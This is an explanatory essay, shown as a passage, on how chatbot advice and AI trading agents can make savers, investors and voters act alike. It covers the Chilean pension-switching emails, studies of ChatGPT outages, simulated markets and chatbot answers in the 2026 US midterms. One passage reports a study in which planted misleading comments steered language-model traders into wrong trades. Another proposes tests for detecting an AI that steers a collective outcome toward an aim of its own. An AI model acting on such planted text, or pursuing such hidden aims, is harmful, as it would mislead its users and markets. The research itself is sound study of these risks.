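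The effect on the crowd depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is less accurate than people's own information, its users tend to copy the run too. Their choices then mix independent confirmation with repetition, and wider use of the AI makes people more likely to herd on the wrong choice. If the AI is accurate enough, a user who receives advice against the run will follow it and break the run. This reveals the AI's recommendation to others, and everyone eventually follows it. If such an AI is right 90 percent of the time, the crowd ends up wrong the other 10 percent, when the AI is wrong. Between these two levels of accuracy, a small improvement in the AI can make people more likely to herd on the wrong choice.

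This all assumes that people know how common AI advice is and reason about it correctly. The users in the lock-in model instead treated recycled opinions as new evidence, and real people probably fall somewhere in between. Discounting also affects only people who watch others. It can keep the woman from copying her neighbours, but they have already bought the fund, and most savers never see what other savers do. If she asks the same chatbot whether the fund is any good, its answer will add almost nothing to what she has already learned from the five purchases.

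## How the combined influence could be measured

If a million savers ask a chatbot about falling funds in the same week and fewer people than usual sell, the chatbot may be the reason, or people may have stayed calm on their own. To find out, a researcher needs to know how similar the answers were, how much they changed what each saver did, and what overall effect those changes had after other people and prices responded. Similarity is the easiest to measure, because anyone can send a model the same question many times, but it doesn't show how much savers changed their behavior or what the overall effect was.

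### Why similar answers are not enough

If an AI system advises every saver to hold, but all of them were going to hold anyway, its identical answers have no effect. If the advice leads 10,000 would-be sellers to hold and another 10,000 savers to sell, it changes many decisions but leaves total sales unchanged. Even if all the changes go in one direction, the effect on the market depends on how other investors respond. When savers keep the price up by holding, for example, other investors may sell.

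People can become more alike in what they read while their combined attention becomes less concentrated, as an experiment with newspaper readers shows. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 people who searched The Washington Post's website in late 2024. Everyone searched the same archive, but a randomly chosen group also saw an AI answer above the usual list of articles. Readers who got AI answers had more in common with one another and took in 69 percent more information on the most widely read topics. Yet the ten most popular topics made up a smaller share of what their group read, 36.7 percent compared with 41.1 percent in the other group.

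People's choices can become more alike while their combined choices become less concentrated. Suppose that two of four readers read only about politics, one only about sport and one only about the weather. If all four then divide their time equally between the three topics, their reading becomes much more similar, but politics falls from half of all reading to a third.

Lee and colleagues counted an AI answer as read if it appeared on the screen. When they counted only the articles that people opened, the most widely read topics reached 35.1 percent of readers with AI answers and 36.9 percent of readers without them. So the extra overlap came much more from what the website showed people than from what they chose to open.

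Kohli found a similar gap in simulated markets. He created 240 economies with random settings and checked which measurements from the first half of each predicted its worst bouts of selling in the second half. In the economies he had set aside for testing, the correlation between the AI agents' views explained 12 percent of the variation, and the concentration of AI providers explained none. An index based on the total flow of the agents' trades, the volatility of prices and the effect of trades on prices explained 56 percent. Agents with similar views mostly moved money from one share to another, which crowded particular shares without causing a market-wide sell-off.

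### From one question to a market

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten million savers own a falling fund, and a fifth of them would sell it this week without the chatbot. One saver in ten asks the chatbot about it. The chatbot recommends holding in 70 percent of its answers, recommends selling in 10 percent and takes no side in the rest, regardless of what the saver was inclined to do. When the advice contradicts a saver's plan, she changes her mind one time in ten.

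| Step | Savers |
|---|---|
| Own the fund | 10,000,000 |
| Ask the chatbot (10% of owners) | 1,000,000 |
| Receive advice to hold (70% of those who ask) | 700,000 |
| Would otherwise have sold (20% of that group) | 140,000 |
| Hold because of the advice (10% of those would-be sellers) | 14,000 |
| Receive advice to sell (10% of those who ask) | 100,000 |
| Would otherwise have held (80% of that group) | 80,000 |
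| Sell because of the advice (10% of those would-be holders) | 8,000 |
| Net reduction in sales | 6,000 |

The chatbot recommends holding seven times as often as selling, but it prevents less than twice as many sales as it causes. Most savers were going to hold anyway, so advice to hold changes few decisions. An auditor who read only the chatbot's answers would probably expect a much larger effect than 6,000 sales out of two million.

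Other investors then respond to the firmer price. Suppose they take it as a chance to sell, and make one extra sale for every two that the market avoids overall. They sell 2,000 more, and the net reduction is 4,000. If they are reassured instead, and hold back one sale for every two that the market avoids, they sell 6,000 fewer and the net reduction is 12,000. The same advice, followed by the same people, could therefore have an effect three times as large in one market as in another.

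### The definition of performative power

Performative power, the measure that Hardt and colleagues introduced, asks how far a provider could move its users by changing its algorithm. They define it as:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], where the sum runs over every user u in U

- U is the set of users, |U| is their number, and u is one of them.
- F is the set of changes that the provider could make, and f is one of these changes.
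- z(u) is what user u does under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is what she would do if the provider made change f.
- dist measures how far apart those two outcomes are.
- E averages over chance, since the same person might not always act in the same way.
- sup, short for supremum, picks the change with the largest average effect.

In the example, U is the million savers who ask the chatbot, and the distance is 1 if a change would reverse a saver's decision and 0 otherwise. Suppose the provider could make every answer recommend holding, or make every answer recommend selling. If we ignore how prices would respond, the all-hold version would reverse 14,000 decisions, those of the 8,000 savers who now sell on the chatbot's advice and of 6,000 would-be sellers who now get no advice to hold. The all-sell version would reverse 86,000, because 72,000 more would-be holders would sell, as would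 the 14,000 savers whom the chatbot now persuades to hold. The provider's performative power is the larger figure divided by a million, or 0.086.

The provider may never use this capacity. Today's answers change only 22,000 decisions compared with having no chatbot. The result also depends heavily on which changes are considered available to the provider, since a chatbot that told everybody to sell might soon lose its users.

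A researcher who can test only one change still gets a lower bound on P. For example, testing only the all-hold version would show that P was at least 0.014. But the formula adds up distances regardless of direction. If a change makes 10,000 savers hold and another 10,000 sell, it counts as 20,000 reversed decisions, although total sales stay the same. To learn about the combined effect on a market or an election, researchers also need the average change with its sign.

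### Four kinds of study

| Design | What it identifies | Who can run it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of a chatbot | The effect of losing one adviser everywhere at once, including the response of prices | Anyone with outage times and records of what people did | People wait or ask a rival, and news can cause both the outage and unusual behaviour |
| Staggered release | The effect of a new version or feature on a whole country or group | Anyone, if release dates and outcomes are public | Only some people use the new version, and effects can cross borders |
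| Randomised answers | The effect of one kind of answer rather than another on those who receive it | The provider, or a company that runs its own service | Both groups face the same prices and talk to each other |
| Browser extension | The effect of altered pages on volunteers | Independent researchers | Samples are small and leave out phone apps |

An outage removes an AI adviser from all its users at once, which few experiments could do, and gives prices time to respond. Researchers have used ChatGPT outages to study share trading. The main danger is that news can affect both chatbot use and trading. Bad news might send so many savers to the chatbot that it crashes, and also send them to their brokers. Trading would then have been unusual even without the outage. An outage with an unrelated cause, such as a faulty software update, gives a much cleaner comparison.

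Outages are also hard to interpret because people can switch chatbots. A saver who can't reach ChatGPT may ask Gemini and get the same advice, so the outage wouldn't change the saver's decision even if the advice influenced it. An outage therefore measures only the influence one chatbot adds to that of its rivals, which could be far less than the influence of chatbots in general.

Staggered releases can help researchers measure this influence. Google made AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France that year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used this gap to study visits to Wikipedia in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). They compared almost 500,000 English articles with their German versions, because a large part of the English edition's audience is American.

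After the release of AI Overviews, average monthly visits from search engines fell to 84.3 percent of their earlier level for the English articles and to 89.2 percent for the German ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 94.5 percent, so visits to the English articles were about 5.5 percent lower than the German trend would predict. A comparison with French articles gave 4.8 percent. The calculation assumes that, without AI Overviews, visits to both editions would have changed in the same proportion.

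These figures understate the effect on people who saw a summary. Only about 40 percent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed summaries for only some searches. If the whole loss came from American readers, their visits would have fallen by about 14 percent.

The design suits Wikipedia better than it would suit the savers. If a new version of a chatbot persuaded Americans to hold a fund, the fund's price would also rise for Germans who owned it, so Germany could no longer serve as a comparison for what happens without the new version.

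A provider can randomly vary its answers, as The Washington Post did with its search page, and compare the groups that receive different ones. News can't explain a difference between the groups because it reaches both. But both groups also face the same prices, so the comparison misses any effect the advice has through prices. In the invented example, the trial would detect the 6,000 sales that the advice prevented directly, but couldn't show whether the final figure was 4,000 or 12,000.

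To capture the rest, a provider could randomise whole markets or towns instead of individuals. It might pick 50 funds at random, change its answers about them, and compare their prices with those of 50 others. For a local election, it might vary from town to town the share of users who get altered answers, which would also capture the effect of what those users tell their neighbours. Such trials could do harm, and deliberately moving fund prices might well be illegal. A safer trial would vary something like whether the answer gives arguments on both sides.

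Outsiders can run experiments without the provider's help by using a browser extension to change what volunteers see. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, did this over five months with 85 people who used Google and Bing. Each time a participant searched, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped some results, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 percent. Moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points. Google's performative power over these participants was therefore at least 0.27, as measured by clicks on the result it ranked first.

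The calculation requires that changing the results of one search doesn't affect how people respond to other searches. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes small, showed the same arrangement when someone repeated a search, and ignored each person's first four days. Larger changes can force a study to stop early. In the European Commission's case against Google, a Bing experiment had to stop after a week because its changes made the results noticeably worse.

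Their extension only hid or rearranged existing content, but a test of advice has to change the words. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes an extension that replaces content on Reddit, a discussion site, with text written by researchers. The altered text and the participants' replies pass only between the participants' browsers and the researchers' server, so other Reddit users never see them. This protects those users from the experiment but rules out measuring how participants influence them.

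A comparison without randomisation can easily mislead. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. But Google decides which searches get a summary, and it may choose searches that rarely lead to clicks anyway, such as one for the height of a mountain. In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) planned a trial in which an extension hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group. According to their account in ProMarket, over 1,000 people took part for two weeks, and when a summary appeared, it cut clicks on ordinary links to other sites by 39.8 percent.

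This is several times the loss that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found for Wikipedia, but the two results don't conflict, because the trial measured the effect when a summary appeared, while the Wikipedia average included many readers who never saw one. Wikipedia may also lose fewer visitors than other websites, and people who volunteer for a trial may search differently from others.

The biggest weakness of using browser extensions to study chatbots may be that extensions don't record use in apps, where most use seems to happen. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also recruited people they trusted, through personal contact and email, so their participants were not representative of the public.

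### Pooling totals without exposing individuals

No single provider can see the combined effect, because people use different chatbots and firms can't simply share their clients' records. For AI agents that trade, Kohli proposes that each platform divide each client's net purchases for the day by the usual size of that client's trades, cap extreme values and add up the results. A supervisor would need only the total across all platforms.

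That total is enough to measure how closely people move together, because it varies more when they are more correlated. If S is the total for N clients on a given day, the effective number of independent deciders is N² divided by the average of S². In the earlier example, the total for a million traders was typically about 100,000 away from zero, which again gives an effective number of about 100.

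The formula assumes that each client's trades average zero. A shared tendency to buy would make S² larger every day and look like correlation, so a supervisor should first subtract the average total and report it separately.

Secure aggregation keeps the data private by letting the supervisor learn the sum without seeing each platform's contribution. Suppose three platforms have totals of 300, −100 and 50. Each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts. The supervisor might then receive 9,300, −2,100 and −6,950. None of these reveals a platform's real total, but they still add up to 250.

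The sum could still expose a client if somebody already knew everyone else's trades. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the sum, so that any published result would be almost as likely without the client's data. The parameter ε sets how strict this protection is. At ε = 0.5, including her data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of about 1.65, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions.

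In Kohli's simulation, with ε at 0.5 across 1,260 daily totals, the typical error in the effective number was 0.2 percent for 100,000 clients and 0.002 percent for ten million. The error shrinks because the noise has to hide only one person, so it stays the same size as the crowd grows, while the swings of a correlated crowd get larger. Acting on a single day's total is harder. With 100,000 clients, the noise triggered a proposed limit on trading on 23 percent more of the days. Kohli assumes that the platforms run the procedure correctly, and his analysis covers collusion only as far as the standard safeguards do.

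A further difficulty with advice is that OpenAI could count how many of its answers recommended holding, but only the saver's broker knows whether she sold. Pooled answers would show what the advice favoured, and pooled trades would show how far people traded in the same direction, perhaps because of the news, but neither would show whether people acted on the advice. Combining the method with randomised answers could solve this if brokers reported separate totals for the two groups, although brokers would then have to learn which group each client was in.

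### A test for direction

An experimenter can check whether anything is steering towards a collective result by changing how strongly people respond to the advice and seeing whether later advice compensates for the change. Suppose that, without advice, 500 of 1,000 savers would hold a fund. Three quarters of the chatbot's answers recommend holding and a quarter recommend selling, which raises the number of holders to 600. The experimenter then attaches a warning to every answer, which halves its influence. If the mix of answers stays the same, 550 savers hold. Every answer would have to recommend holding to bring the number back to 600.

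If the answers shift until about 600 savers hold again, and the same happens after other changes in the response, something is probably tracking that number. If they don't shift, there is no sign of an aim, provided that information about the number of holders could have reached the model or the company. Without that information, neither could have corrected for the change.

A fixed rule can sometimes compensate by accident. A chatbot that recommends holding more firmly whenever prices fall will persuade some savers not to sell. The experimenter should therefore also reverse how savers respond to the advice, as with the contrary savers who did the opposite of what they were told. Only a system aiming at the price would then reverse its advice.

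Retraining can also look like steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that a model repeatedly retrained on the results of its own predictions can settle at a stable point, where retraining on the latest data no longer changes it. This happens under certain mathematical conditions, including that people don't react too strongly to the predictions. If somebody altered the model slightly, retraining would return it to the stable point, as though it had a goal.

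Changing how strongly people respond to a forecast distinguishes a model retrained to predict accurately from a system trying to keep the risk at a certain level. In the earlier example of a self-fulfilling forecast, the chance that a fund falls is 30 percent plus half of the forecast, and retraining settles at an accurate forecast of 60 percent. Suppose savers become less responsive, so that the chance is 30 percent plus a quarter of the forecast. The next versions of the model predict 45 percent, then about 41, and settle at 40. A system trying to keep the risk at 60 percent would instead raise its forecast to the maximum of 100 percent, which would bring the risk to 55.

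The experimenter can also hold parts of the system fixed to find out what causes the adjustment. If the advice compensates while the model's weights and instructions stay the same, the model must be using information from its conversations or from web search. If the advice compensates only in the next version of the model, the cause is the training or the company's decisions. Outsiders could run these tests in a simulated market. With real users, they would need the provider's help or a change such as a new law requiring warnings on financial advice.

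The four positions make different predictions about these tests:

| Position | If the provider changes the answers | If users respond less to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Users work as one actuator | The collective result changes reliably | The effect shrinks, unless something is controlling the actuator |
| Correlated behaviour is not agency | The collective result may change a great deal | The effect shrinks, and later advice does not aim to restore it |
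| The agency lies in the developer | The collective result changes when the company changes the model | The advice adjusts through the company's feedback, towards whatever the company is pursuing |
| Users remain separate deciders | The collective result hardly changes | There was little effect to lose |

Changing the answers can therefore help decide whether users are an actuator or remain separate deciders, but it provides no evidence about aims. Changing how users respond can provide that evidence, but it can't settle the first question. If later advice never compensated for the change, it would be hard to maintain that users and the model form a single agent. Users could still be an actuator, since a boiler on a timer is one too, even without feedback.

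## Evidence from financial markets

In July 2011 a small Chilean firm called Felices y Forrados ("Happy and Loaded") began telling people when to move their pension savings. Workers in Chile must pay 10 percent of their income into a personal pension account and choose between five funds. Fund A is the riskiest and holds mostly shares, while Fund E holds almost only Chilean bonds. Anyone can ask to switch on any day. For about $20 a year, the firm emailed subscribers whenever it thought they should switch, with little explanation.

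These subscribers were much like the savers who ask a chatbot about a falling fund. Each controlled only their own account, they had no agreement with one another, and the firm could only advise them.

### What the Chilean emails moved

Da, Larrain and colleagues (2018), in *Destabilizing Financial Advice*, found that the emails set off large, coordinated flows of money that moved share prices and made the market more volatile. Their 2016 working paper, *Coordinated Noise Trading*, describes the first 15 recommendations, all of which were to switch between Fund A and Fund E. Once the firm became popular, an email typically triggered at least 10,000 switches within a few days. Each round of switches moved $1 billion to $5 billion, or 10 to 20 percent of the funds' assets.

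On the first trading day after an email, Chilean share prices moved about 1 percent in the recommended direction, relative to share prices worldwide. The move disappeared within 15 trading days, which suggests that the emails contained no news about the companies' value.

The firm tended to recommend shares after they had done well for a week, so prices might have kept rising without any email. When Da and colleagues controlled for recent returns and other economic data, the first-day move shrank to 0.77 percent but remained statistically significant. They also identified the market conditions that made a recommendation more likely, and found 17 dates with similar conditions between 2003 and 2006, before the firm existed. Share prices did not move significantly after those dates.

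Prices also moved by 0.64 percent on the day before an email. Some investors may have anticipated the email, since the firm later put a traffic-light warning on its website, or the price change may have prompted it. Da and colleagues left this day out of their estimate.

Prices moved on the first day even though a switch took effect only four business days after a saver requested it. Da and colleagues suggest that pension managers began trading early and that other investors traded ahead of them. Cuevas and Bernhardt (2023), in *When financial advice rocks the market*, report that share prices responded without unusually heavy trading, because pension managers mostly shifted other assets that were easier to sell. Da and colleagues, however, found extra trading in the ten largest shares. If Cuevas and Bernhardt are right, prices moved largely because investors expected savers to follow the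 advice, so a population that reliably follows its adviser can affect a market before its own money moves.

The emails also moved the Chilean currency. Fund A keeps about 75 percent of its money abroad and Fund E only about 6 percent, so people who switched from E to A were buying dollars, probably without thinking about it. *Pension Fund Flows, Exchange Rates, and Covered Interest Rate Parity* (Aldunate, Da and colleagues, 2023) reports that a recommendation to switch between the two funds made pension managers trade almost $850 million in pesos, which moved the exchange rate by 0.59 percent over a few days. *Financial advisory firms, asset reallocation and price pressure in the FOREX market* (Pinto-Avalos, Bowe and Hyde), a working paper from Chile's central bank, also found significant pressure on the peso.

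Nothing suggests that the firm was trying to move the peso. It made recommendations about shares and bonds, and Aldunate and colleagues describe the currency trades as an unintended consequence. The firm's advice responded to recent share prices, which its followers had helped to move, so there was a feedback loop. But the feedback was weak, since recent returns and economic data explained at most 1 percent of the variation in its recommendations. The savers therefore look like a collective actuator that affected the currency without anyone directing that effect.

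### Who followed the emails

By 2020 the firm had 130,000 paying subscribers and 690,000 followers on Facebook. Aldunate and colleagues could not see who subscribed, so they counted switches that matched a recommendation and took effect between 4 and 17 days after it. From March 2014 to February 2020, 45 percent of all switches matched, and 383,716 people made at least one of them. They were roughly 4 percent of the people in the pension system.

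Some of these matches must be coincidences, because the firm sent an email about every two weeks in 2018. But among people who switched dozens of times, the matching share rose to almost 80 percent. The flows are also better evidence of uptake than self-reports. They jumped just after the emails, which came at irregular intervals. It is hard to see why so many people would otherwise have switched in those weeks.

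Aldunate and colleagues found that following the advice did worse than staying in Fund A in six of the eight years after 2012, although the differences were rarely statistically significant. Cuevas, Bernhardt and Sanclemente (2020), in *Following the Pied Piper of Pensioners*, used survey and administrative data and concluded that the advice had badly hurt followers, even though they were wealthy, well educated and financially sophisticated. Aldunate and colleagues found that followers had smaller balances than other people who switched funds, but this may only mean that frequent switchers are even wealthier.

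Pension managers kept more cash and fewer Chilean shares and bonds in Funds A and E to be ready for the next wave of switches. This could lower long-term returns for everyone in those funds, including people who never read the emails.

The case shows that separate savers can move a national market by following one adviser, but chatbots probably have a smaller effect per user. Felices y Forrados sent everybody the same instruction at the same time, whereas a chatbot answers different questions throughout the day and may give different answers. The savers also had a reason to hurry if they expected others to move their money. A fund could pay out at most 5 percent of its assets per day, first come, first served, so if a fifth of the money was leaving, the last people in the queue waited up to four extra days. Da and colleagues concluded that these trading restrictions made the flows larger,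 so the shared adviser was not the only cause.

### What happened when ChatGPT went down

The best-known evidence about chatbots and share prices comes from outages. The working paper *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. The outages lasted 101 minutes on average.

For each share, he compared every five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. This removes the effects of lasting differences between companies and of the time of day. The final sample covers 2,340 companies and about 1.56 million intervals.

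The study concerns retail investors, meaning individuals who trade for themselves. US brokers often have these investors' orders filled away from the exchanges, at a price a fraction of a cent better than the public quote. The study uses that fraction to identify retail trades and to tell purchases from sales.

| Measure | During outages, compared with normal | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
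| Retail trading volume | 5.6% lower | Yes |
| Number of retail trades | 6.3% lower | Yes |
| Returns explained by the strongest common pattern, whole market | 11.4%, down from 17.0% | Yes |
| Retail order imbalance explained in the same way, whole market | 3.0%, down from 3.2% | No |
| Average size of the retail order imbalance | 0.5 points higher, from about 29 | No |
| Variability of the retail order imbalance | About 1% higher | Yes |
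| Volatility specific to single companies | 12.1% lower | Yes |
| Volatility of the whole market | 27.5% lower | Yes |

The fall in trading suggests that some people used ChatGPT when deciding whether to trade, and waited or gave up when they could not reach it. The main claim in He's paper is that ChatGPT also makes investors think alike, so their mistakes, which would normally cancel out, move the whole market instead.

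Part of the evidence for this comes from principal component analysis, in which the first component is the pattern of joint movement that explains the most variation in returns. If all shares always rose and fell in step, the first component would explain all of the variation. It explained 17.0 percent in normal periods and 11.4 percent during outages, so shares moved together less when ChatGPT was down.

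The method may have produced some of this gap. The study pooled five days for the normal periods, so they contain about five times as many intervals as the outages. Because short samples can show strong patterns by chance, the study subtracted the patterns that unrelated shares would show. But this correction tends to remove too much when shares really do move together, especially in short samples. A second measure, which compares periods of equal length, also showed less joint movement during outages, although the result was only weakly significant.

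### Did people take the same side?

If a chatbot influences investors collectively, its users should end up on the same side of the market. Order imbalance measures this as the number of purchases minus the number of sales, divided by all trades, so 60 purchases and 40 sales give an imbalance of 20 percent. If ChatGPT had been pushing investors toward either buying or selling, the average size of the imbalance should have shrunk during ChatGPT outages. Instead, it rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance.

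He did find that the imbalance varied about 1 percent more during outages, and took this as a sign that ChatGPT normally coordinates trades. A simpler explanation is that there were 6.3 percent fewer trades, and the balance of trades varies more by chance when there are fewer of them. If people decided independently, that drop alone would make the imbalance vary about 3 percent more, which could account for the result.

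Steadier trading also may not be evidence of a shared adviser, since the million correlated traders in the earlier example had much larger swings than independent ones. A shared adviser could make trading steadier by favoring buying or selling for hours at a time, but then the average imbalance should have been larger when ChatGPT was working, and He found no sign that it was.

The fall in volatility is harder to dismiss, and it was largest for the market as a whole, as He's explanation predicts. But a drop of more than a quarter in market volatility is surprisingly large if it came from losing about a twentieth of retail trading. Professional investors may also have lost a tool they used, or the outage days may have been calmer for other reasons.

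That second possibility matters because the 1.56 million intervals come from only 21 events. One outage lasted a full trading day and accounted for 18 percent of all outage time. Another fell on the afternoon of December 26, 2024, when many investors were presumably on holiday. The results on trading activity barely changed when he left out days with company news, major economic announcements and short outages. He also repeated the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier. The number of trades then appeared to fall by 2.4 per interval, compared with 4.1 for the real outages. The smaller figure isn't statistically significant, but it is more than half of the real one, so other differences between the days could explain part of the result.

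He's study had no data on individual accounts and no record of what people asked ChatGPT or what it answered, so it can't show that any of the chatbot's users traded alike. Someone might have asked whether to sell a share, or only for a summary of an earnings report. The estimates therefore combine the effect of advice with that of faster reading.

### Can ChatGPT both mislead and inform a market?

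Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, also used ChatGPT outages but reached a more favourable conclusion. Like He, they found that trading volume, volatility and the effect of each trade on prices all fell during outages. They interpreted this as a loss of informed trading. People who understand a company's news move its price when they trade, so prices move less if those people lose a useful tool. They also found that, in the long run, trading with the help of AI makes prices better reflect what companies are worth.

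He tried to distinguish informed selling from overreaction by looking at prices after people sold. The price should fall and stay down if sellers know something, but recover if they are overreacting. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling preceded lower prices for about 15 minutes and higher prices three to five days later, which is consistent with overreaction. This pattern weakened or reversed during outages. But the difference between outages and normal periods was mostly significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest standard that economists usually accept, and prices showed no similar reversal after heavy buying.

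Both conclusions could be true because they concern different periods. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. Without AI, investors take a month to work this out, and the price rises gradually. With AI, they push the price to $112 within an hour, and it settles at $110 by the end of the week. A researcher who looked at the first week would see an overreaction. Over the month, though, the price would be much closer to $110 with AI than without it.

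The two studies may also concern different investors and companies. Cheng and colleagues found that outages reduced trading most in companies with fresh news and in those owned by institutions that trade often. The results on overreaction in He's study concern individual investors, and were weaker for companies with a lot of recent news. ChatGPT might help people understand news when there is some, and give them all much the same vague impression when there isn't. This is a guess, because neither study examined ChatGPT's answers.

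Two other studies that He summarises examine individual behaviour more directly. Ecker and colleagues analysed questions to a major AI provider and linked the use of AI to more informed trading, but also to shares that were harder to trade without moving the price. The tone of the answers also matched same-day price movements, although both could have followed from the same news. Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov used account records from the time of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The ban made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, but did not affect their adjusted returns. Access to ChatGPT therefore seems to have made these investors' holdings more varied, which is the opposite of what He's theory would suggest.

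### When software does the trading

The evidence so far concerns people who could ignore the advice. Simulations tend to study AI agents that place the trades themselves, so the AI's choices are always carried out. Results from these simulations can't be applied directly to savers who ask a chatbot and then decide.

Ross and colleagues, who found that more capable models trade more alike, also built a simulated market to test whether that similarity does harm. The market has one share, whose true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 after a third of the run and drops to $90 after two thirds. Some traders buy and sell at random, and the rest are copies of one language model, which sees both the price and an estimate of the true value. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were models. Similar behaviour helped here because all the copies were right about which way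 the price should move.

Ross and colleagues then gave every model eight comments per round claiming that the value estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. When the true value jumped to $120, a model that believed the comments would have put it between about $92 and $96 and, at a price of $100, sold a share it should have bought. In markets made up entirely of models, the average gap between price and true value reached five to seven times its baseline. The percentage of nonzero trades in the right direction fell from 100 percent with neutral comments to 68 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

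This test was extreme because the comments all agreed, appeared in every round and told the models to trade on the lower estimate. No source contradicted them, whereas investors would normally see some disagreement. Still, the test shows that a shared influence can come from the material that models read as well as from the models themselves. Different chatbots that found the same false story online could mislead their users in the same direction, at least if people acted on the answers.

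In Kohli's simulated markets, large market-wide sell-offs came mainly from automatic rules for reducing risk rather than from the agents' similar views. One such rule sells shares when prices become more volatile. Suppose a client keeps 60 percent of her money in shares and the rule caps her portfolio's volatility at 12 percent a year. If volatility rises to 24 percent, the agent halves her shares to 30 percent of her money. Agents with the same rule sell on the same day, which makes prices more volatile and triggers further sales. Another rule halves a client's investments once she has lost more than 15 percent.

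To separate the effect of the rules from that of shared opinions, Kohli compared these agents with a traditional automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The worst sell-offs were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the AI agents. Doubling the agents' share of the market made the worst sell-offs about 39 percent larger. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that held a tenth of the market would have deepened the fall by almost nine percentage points.

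These rules work without anyone asking a question, so they have no direct equivalent when a chatbot only gives advice. A saver who reads an answer on Tuesday evening might sell on Wednesday, on Friday or not at all, which spreads sales out much as staggered reviews do. But Kohli also assumes in the simulation that clients talk to their agents more often after large price changes. People presumably consult chatbots more during a crash too, so more of them would receive advice at the same time. The difference between advice and automatic rules could also matter less as chatbots gain the ability to act. A saver who told an agent to sell whenever her fund fell by 15 percent would have turned advice into one of Kohli's automatic rules.

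### Which remedies might work

The danger in Kohli's simulation came from rules that act at the same moment, so the effective remedies varied their timing. Kohli gave agents different settings for their rules, spread each trade over several days, and added a circuit breaker that limits the agents' trading. Together these steps reduced the worst sell-offs by 63 percent, with no measurable cost to clients. Varying the settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, and spreading out trades worked best for rules that respond to losses.

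Spreading clients across more AI providers made the worst sell-offs slightly worse, by 0.2 percent. Adding random variation to the agents' views also made them worse. However, having more providers did limit the damage a compromised model could do. At the market shares Kohli used, such a model could do about 5.7 times as much damage as in a market with many equal providers, because so many clients would depend on it.

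Chile's experience is a reason to be cautious about slowing trades. Its daily limit on pension fund withdrawals also spread trades over several days, but it gave savers who knew about the queue a reason to join it early. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and don't race one another. With people, or agents that can anticipate a delay, slowing trades might cause the rush it was meant to prevent. Executing trades in random order could remove the advantage of being first, but not the wish to sell before prices fall.

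Financial regulators have taken the risk of herding seriously for some time. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, published a report on AI in 2024, and the Bank of England published one in April 2025. He lists both among the warnings that generative AI could create a new risk to the financial system by making investors herd. Kohli cites them for the related concerns that the industry relies on a few providers and that these providers' models lead firms and investors to act alike.

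The two concerns may need different responses. If Kohli is right, breaking up a concentrated market for AI models would limit the damage from one faulty or hijacked model but would do little to prevent a general sell-off. Both reports appeared before He's study, which offers some support for the warning about herding but does not show that ChatGPT's users trade on the same side.

Chile's pension regulator warned about frequent switching as early as 2013, and later introduced capital requirements that were largely intended to drive advisory firms like Felices y Forrados out of the market. The firm closed in 2021 because it could not meet them. In 2023 a court fined it about $40,000 for false advertising because it had shown customers only its best past returns.

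## Evidence from elections and political opinion

If a chatbot's answer moves a vote from one candidate to another, nothing in the count offsets it, whereas when savers hold on to a falling fund, other investors can sell and undo part of the effect. A few hundred votes sometimes decide who governs. Researchers could roughly match the Chilean emails with requests to switch funds, but they can't match what a chatbot told people with how they voted, because ballots are secret. They rely instead on surveys of who asked chatbots, audits of the answers and experiments on people's opinions.

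### How many voters asked a chatbot

About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But in Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, only 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Of that group, 76 percent wanted to know where the candidates stood, and 40 percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, wanted suggestions for how to vote.

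Other surveys give much higher figures. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that two in five Americans surveyed by the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan group, said they had used AI tools to search for election information. "AI tools" is a broader term than "chatbots", so some people may have counted the AI summaries above their search results.

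Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* describes a Yale experiment with about 2,500 people who use chatbots at least weekly, in which 36 percent asked for help choosing a candidate. Some of them presumably asked because they were taking part in a study about the election. Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations with Claude from October and found that 0.51 percent were about elections or voting.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026) found that chatbots were the main source of election results for 1 percent of adults and 2 percent of those under 30. Finding out who won is much simpler than deciding whom to vote for, so we can infer little from this about how people use chatbots for voting advice.

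### What the chatbots told them

The most realistic audit came from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). In the last days before the vote, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT political questions through their own accounts. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). According to CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most.

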